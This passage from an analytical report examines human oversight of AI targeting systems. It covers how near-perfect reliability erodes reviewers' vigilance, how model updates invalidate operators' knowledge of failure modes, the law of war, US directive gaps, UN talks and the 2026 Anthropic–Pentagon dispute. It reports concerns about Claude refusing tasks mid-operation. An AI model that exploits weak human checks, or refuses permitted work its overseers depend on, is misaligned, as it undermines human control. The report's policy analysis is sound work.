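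The Vincennes case offers some support for this view, since the ship's computers had the aircraft's altitude right when several of the crew had it wrong. DASH-3 offers more support. But Aegis only measured the altitude and left the identification to people, and DASH-3 was about planning. Patriot did classify its targets, and two of its errors were fatal. A direct test would give the same images to rested reviewers, tired reviewers and the software, and count how often each mistook a civilian vehicle for a launcher or missed a real launcher. The software might well make fewer mistakes than the reviewers on familiar vehicles in clear weather, but more when the enemy starts using a new disguise.

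### Why reliable systems are hard to oversee

Vasankari describes a paradox in the human oversight that law and policy require. Commanders will use an autonomous system only if it seems extremely reliable, preferably more reliable than a person, but an operator who sees it work almost flawlessly has little reason to question it. An operator who distrusts the system too much loses its advantages, while one who trusts it too much becomes a "surrogate scapegoat" for its errors. The argument is conceptual, but Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate machines supports the part about trust.

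Suppose an officer reviews 30 nominations an hour, the rate in the earlier approval queue. If one in ten is wrong, the officer sees three mistakes an hour and stays in practice. If one in a thousand is wrong, the officer sees a mistake about once every 33 hours, or once in about four shifts. If the officer catches 60 per cent of the mistakes in the first case and only 5 per cent in the second, then out of every 1,000 nominations the officer approves 40 wrong ones with the unreliable system and about one with the reliable one.

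With these invented figures, the reliable system is much safer even though its human check hardly works, so the paradox is a poor argument for less reliable software. But the officer's approval adds almost no protection, and nobody should count it as a second safeguard. The force is also exposed if the enemy changes tactics and the error rate suddenly rises, because the officer has had little practice at finding mistakes.

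Vasankari proposes that people support the system instead of second-guessing it. The operator would ask, "Does he or she know something the system does not?" This is a good question for someone with local knowledge, such as the analyst who noticed years before the strike that the building in Minab was no longer part of the base. But an officer with 20 seconds has no time to find out what the analyst knew.

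Commanders could also measure oversight directly. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into baggage scans to test whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could similarly add known false nominations to an officer's queue, with a reliable block to stop any of them from reaching a weapon. This would keep the officer in practice and show how many errors get through, but it would also lengthen the queue.

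### When the model changes between missions

Operators learn where a tool tends to fail, as did the soldiers who switched off algorithms when their accuracy fell. An update can make some of that experience useless. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 per cent of its nominations, mostly because it mistakes fuel tankers for launchers. The officers know this and catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 2 per cent of all nominations are wrong but still approved. An update fixes the tanker problem but makes the model mistake timber lorries for launchers. The model's error rate falls to 8 per cent, but the officers catch only 20 per cent of the unfamiliar errors, so 6.4 per cent of nominations are now wrong but still approved, more than three times the share before the update.

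Central updates can cause this problem too. Decentralised learning makes the problem worse if it updates models more often or lets units' models diverge. With plain federated averaging, every unit receives the same model, so officers can share what they learn about its faults. If 20 units each tune their own version, an officer who moves to another brigade has to learn a new set of weaknesses, and a headquarters that reviews nominations from all 20 has to keep track of every set.

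None of the experiments described here tested how operators respond when a model they have got used to is replaced by another. In the aircraft-identification studies, the advice was right or wrong at random, so participants could not learn where the adviser tended to fail. DASH-2 and DASH-3 compared planners, not operators before and after a change of model. The Patriot case is the closest. Hawley describes how the system gradually became more automated over 25 years while the crews' training failed to keep up, but a jointly trained model could change within weeks.

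Frequent updates might also help. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people watch a machine more closely when its accuracy varies, so an operator who expects each update to bring new faults may check more carefully. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could let operators get used to one model, then replace it with another that has the same error rate but makes different mistakes. They would tell only some of the operators what had changed.

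Vasankari points out that updating a model invalidates earlier assurance, or at least calls for new tests. Testers could also use those tests to help operators, by running the old and new models on the same images and showing officers where the answers differ. But after joint training, testers could not inspect the new images behind the change, so a new weakness may go unnoticed until an officer has approved a nomination based on it. A commander who considers that too risky could keep the same model throughout an operation and accept that it will miss some newly camouflaged launchers.

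## What law and policy require of human control

The law of war places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. Most of these duties take time, so they limit how far a force can lawfully shorten the kill chain. However, the law of war does not mention artificial intelligence, and no treaty requires a person to approve each attack.

### Duties that take time

The fullest statement of these duties is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Britain and China have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts the core duties as customary law, which binds every state.

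Under the duty of distinction, forces may attack fighters and military objects but not civilians. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Verifying the launcher may take a second drone flight. Under the duty of proportionality, they must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a smaller warhead or warning people nearby. If it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack.

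Software can supply much of the information for these decisions. It might estimate that a rocket fired at an enemy launcher would kill three people in a nearby house. Whether three deaths are excessive depends on the military advantage of destroying the launcher, which is greater if it is about to fire at a city than if it has broken down. The treaty gives no formula for weighing deaths against military advantage and leaves that judgement to the people who plan or decide on the attack. It does not specify who must cancel an attack, so in practice that duty falls on anyone with the power to stop it, including a drone operator who sees a bus pull up near the target.

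A faster chain can make some mistakes less likely. Suppose civilian vehicles pass the launcher at random, one every 30 minutes on average. If 20 minutes separate the last look from the impact, the chance that at least one vehicle arrives in between is 49 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if the gap is 2 minutes. Shortening the time after the decision therefore tends to protect civilians, but shortening the time for the decision itself may put them at greater risk.

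"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. If a missile will hit a ship in one minute, the law requires only the checks the crew can make in that minute. Feasibility is harder to judge when the commander, not the enemy, has limited the time. A commander could argue that the law judges decisions by the time and information available, and that striking many targets at once is a legitimate way to gain an advantage. But the duty of precaution also covers the choice of weapons and methods, so a commander who chooses a system that leaves 20 seconds for each check must justify that choice too.

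The second argument fits the treaty better. A deadline that the enemy imposes can reduce what is feasible, but one that the commander sets needs a military reason that applies to the particular target. In the case of the school in Minab, the reason did not apply. Better technology can also make more precautions feasible. If software can compare a target with a current list of schools in two seconds, skipping the check is hard to defend.

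### What the American directive demands

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander who decides where, when and against what to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgement.

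The directive does set other conditions. Weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators need training and understandable controls.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A type of vehicle does not count as a specific group, so if a commander sends a drone to attack any launcher it finds in a valley, the drone is autonomous. A drone that homes in on one vehicle chosen by its operator, as many Ukrainian drones do, is semi-autonomous even if it loses its radio link on the way.

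Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack, as long as they target objects and not people. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review.

Under these exemptions, a weapon that attacks only targets an officer has approved avoids the senior review, however little time the officer spends on each one. The same weapon would normally need the review if no officer approved its targets. An approval that adds almost no checking can therefore reduce the scrutiny a weapon receives.

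The directive applies only to weapon systems, including those that use software to identify, track or prioritise targets, so it may not cover a targeting aid. It covers a recognition model on an armed drone, but probably not the same model on a headquarters server running Maven, even if it nominates the same launcher as a target.

The Pentagon has broader guidelines for "responsible AI", but these come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, too few to represent the whole department. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once in use. A force cannot safely keep retraining models without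 such monitoring. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not, for example, the CIA, which has used armed drones. The group also called for open reviews and few waivers.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum keeps commanders responsible and accountable, and calls for AI that people can monitor and correct. A week later, in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of the risks of shortening tests or limiting human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*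 (2026) also reports his concern that an enemy might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems.

The deadline passed on 3 September. On 16 September, Oliverio still cited the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's requirement, and the department does not appear to have published a replacement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

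The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select their own targets. Official statements add to the confusion about this. A defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, which may be true of current practice.

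The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved further from human approval of each attack. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision approved in April. The revised doctrine envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous ones. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas but does not provide the ethical guidelines it says are necessary. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This reply is compatible with the doctrine's passage on future systems because it concerns current ones.

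Congress may set a firmer rule. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but panel approval alone does not make them law.

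### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set before launch. The policy could allow much the same weapons as the American one, though its wording sounds stricter.

In 2021, NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, including human responsibility, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. Under these principles, each member decides whether a person must approve each attack. The allies disagree about a treaty. Belgium was among the countries that proposed negotiating one in November 2026, while the United States opposed binding rules.

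In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It listed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. Many analysts read the list to mean that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, in which case adding an off switch is enough to make it acceptable. The last characteristic is unusual because it treats learning during use as a danger in itself. A weapon that retrained itself in the field would raise that concern, but one that received a tested update between missions probably would not.

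### Two more years of talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. At its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, the members agreed to spend two years working out an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), a group of government experts will develop it and recommend whether it should be binding.

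This was less than most countries wanted. Seven states, not led by any major military power, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states supported a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and Russia's objections to the procedure caused several meetings to be cancelled. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes campaigners who called it a "watered-down mandate".

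The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It points out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did for the treaties banning landmines and cluster bombs. This could produce stronger rules sooner, but the states that make most of the weapons would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with those two treaties.

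Even a strong treaty might leave out many of the systems that shorten the kill chain, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets. Software that nominates a target for an officer to approve could fall outside the treaty, as it may fall outside the American directive.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, fought over whether a company may set limits that the law does not. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this, and the company refused.

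Anthropic considered both uses unsafe. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon argued that once it has bought a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate its operations. American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass a review, so "any lawful use" would include some of them, which made the company's terms stricter than the government's rules.

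Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that governments had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and barred it from defence work. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. In May, military and industry sources told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that Maven's interface still relied on Claude.

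Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under different laws and got opposite results. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and retaliation for the company's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

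On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary, though it did not doubt the company's good intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers at one agency, and that officials feared loss of life if it refused during an operation. The majority held that the law in this case, unlike the one in the California case, did not require a bad motive, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

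The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

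Neither ruling settles whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or wise. A company may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and where the law is loose, its contract may be one of the few firm limits. But nobody elected the company, and commanders cannot plan around software that might refuse commands mid-operation. The June memorandum favours the government, requiring that no commercial entity be able to disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could not send out a retrained model unannounced. But the rule targets companies and adversaries, so it would not obviously cover an ally whose updates change a jointly trained model.

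### When the model keeps learning

The First Additional Protocol also requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. This review is simplest when the weapon stays the same, but a jointly trained model may change every few weeks, and each change could affect which objects it classifies as launchers.

The American directive requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not define "substantially". Smaller changes still need testing, and modifications need a legal review. The table applies these rules to an autonomous drone that hunts launchers.

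| Change to the model | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| More pictures of known launchers in familiar terrain | New tests, but the earlier approval probably still covers it |
| Pictures of launchers with new camouflage | New tests, and a senior review if the disguise differs substantially |
| Training for forest instead of desert | New tests and probably a senior review |
| Fuel trucks added as targets | New tests and almost certainly a senior review |

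Urgent retraining is usually a response to new camouflage, which is also a change in the enemy's countermeasures and can therefore trigger a new review. But the directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram such weapons quickly. A force can meet both requirements only if it agrees in advance which changes count as small.

Officials need to review only the version of the shared model that units will use, not every version produced during, say, 100 rounds of training. Units must therefore keep the copy they are training separate from the copy that nominates targets.

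### Who answers for an ally's data?

Suppose an ally mislabels fuel tankers as launchers, its updates enter the shared model, and another country's battery destroys a civilian tanker as a result. Under the general law of state responsibility, the country that fired is responsible for what its forces did and cannot shift that responsibility to the ally. The ally would share legal responsibility mainly if it knew what it was helping the other country do. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so neither the officer who approved the strike nor the person who mislabelled the images is likely to be guilty of one.

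The Pentagon's position is that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software. This makes it clear who is accountable, but an officer who approves a nomination has no way to discover a mislabelled picture in another country. It would be fairer to hold that officer responsible for the approval and a second officer, who can at least demand tests, responsible for accepting the ally's updates and releasing the model.

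Joint training also conflicts with the directive's requirement that the relevant personnel be able to understand and audit data sources, because each ally keeps its images to itself. The allies could agree to retain their own images and labels and open the relevant ones to investigators after a mistaken strike.

Investigators would start with the nomination, which should record the model's version and keep the image. They could run earlier versions on the same image to find when the model began to mistake the tanker for a launcher. If the error appeared in one training round and persisted, they could find that round among 100 in about seven tests by halving the range each time. That round's records would show which units took part, and each ally could then check its own tanker pictures.

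Storing every update from 20 units over 100 rounds takes about 55 gigabytes for the 27.6-megabyte model used earlier, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. But if secure aggregation hides the individual updates, each ally must keep its own. Removing a suspect ally's updates from the stored rounds would not show exactly how the model would have turned out without them, because the other units trained on a model those updates had already changed. A reliable answer would require retraining without that ally.

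The Pentagon already has a similar requirement for software development. Under a rule that took effect in September, teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A separate rule for weapons could require the same records, plus the labels, the updates and the name of the officer who released the model.

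### What the remedies cost in time

A force can freeze one version of the model for a whole operation. This adds no time to each engagement, but the model becomes more out of date as the operation goes on.

Reviewers can also approve a range of changes in advance. For example, they might allow the model to be retrained on new pictures of the same launchers in the same terrain, if it still passes set tests. American regulators already do this for some medical AI. New types of target would still need a full review.

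The Pentagon's recent policy on counter-drone weapons suggests how long a fast review might take. A memo signed on 28 September calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The services must not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). Approvers can grant interim permission if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The Pentagon reissued the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

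In the earlier example, in which the enemy changed its camouflage every 30 days, a jointly trained update took 18 days including security checks. Adding 10 days of legal review would make it 28, leaving the model out of date 93 per cent of the time. If the change fell within an approved range and confirming this took one day, the update would take 19 days, and the model would be out of date 63 per cent of the time. For a force that wants to update its models quickly, agreeing on the range beforehand may matter more than the training method.

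A commander can hold back a set of test pictures that nobody may use for training. To be 95 per cent confident that a model mistakes fewer than one civilian lorry in 100 for a launcher, testers need about 300 typical pictures of lorries and no mistakes. For one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 pictures, which would take more than eight hours to label at ten seconds each, though running the model on them takes minutes. The commander also has to replace the pictures periodically, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test will eventually fit it to those pictures.

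Keeping logs takes almost no time. A 256-bit code that identifies the exact version of the model takes about 2 milliseconds to send over Link 16 in its fastest ordinary mode.

### Can approval of each attack survive?

Some attacks already arrive too fast for a person to approve each interception. If a dozen missiles will reach a ship within a minute, an officer who needs two minutes per decision cannot approve even one interception. The crew can only set the system's rules beforehand and stop it if it goes wrong. A drone that has lost its link cannot receive approval either, so a force that requires approval at the last moment has to accept that jamming will stop many of its attacks.

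Supporters of more autonomy also cite adversaries' likely use of AI. General Dagvin Anderson, who commands American forces in Africa, called the idea of AI taking over lethal decisions "ghoulish" but told CBS News it would be foolish not to adopt the technology because adversaries will. An officer at the same exercise, who asked not to be named, disagreed and said he would never be comfortable handing over the decisions he is responsible for as an officer. Hegseth told senators on 30 April that AI would not make lethal decisions on the battlefield, but would not directly answer whether that would always be the case.

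An enemy's speed is a good reason to automate a ship's defence against missiles, but a weaker reason to automate attacks on buildings, because buildings stay in place while someone checks them. Requiring an officer to approve each attack also lets the officer weigh the harm to civilians, knowing about the launcher, the house and the three people inside it. A commander who sets general limits in the morning cannot know about that house. But approval protects the people in it only if the officer has time to look. People readily accept a machine's advice, so a hurried approval may protect them no better than careful limits would.

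Mobile launchers lie between these cases, and faster software could help to preserve human approval for strikes on them. In the earlier 20-minute engagement, approval took 5 minutes. If the recognition model cuts identification from 6 minutes to 0.6, and staff match the weapon while the commander considers approval, the engagement takes 11.6 minutes and the commander still has the full 5. That is just fast enough to catch a launcher that stays for 12 minutes. This works only if the headquarters does not use the faster model to send the commander more nominations than one person can examine.
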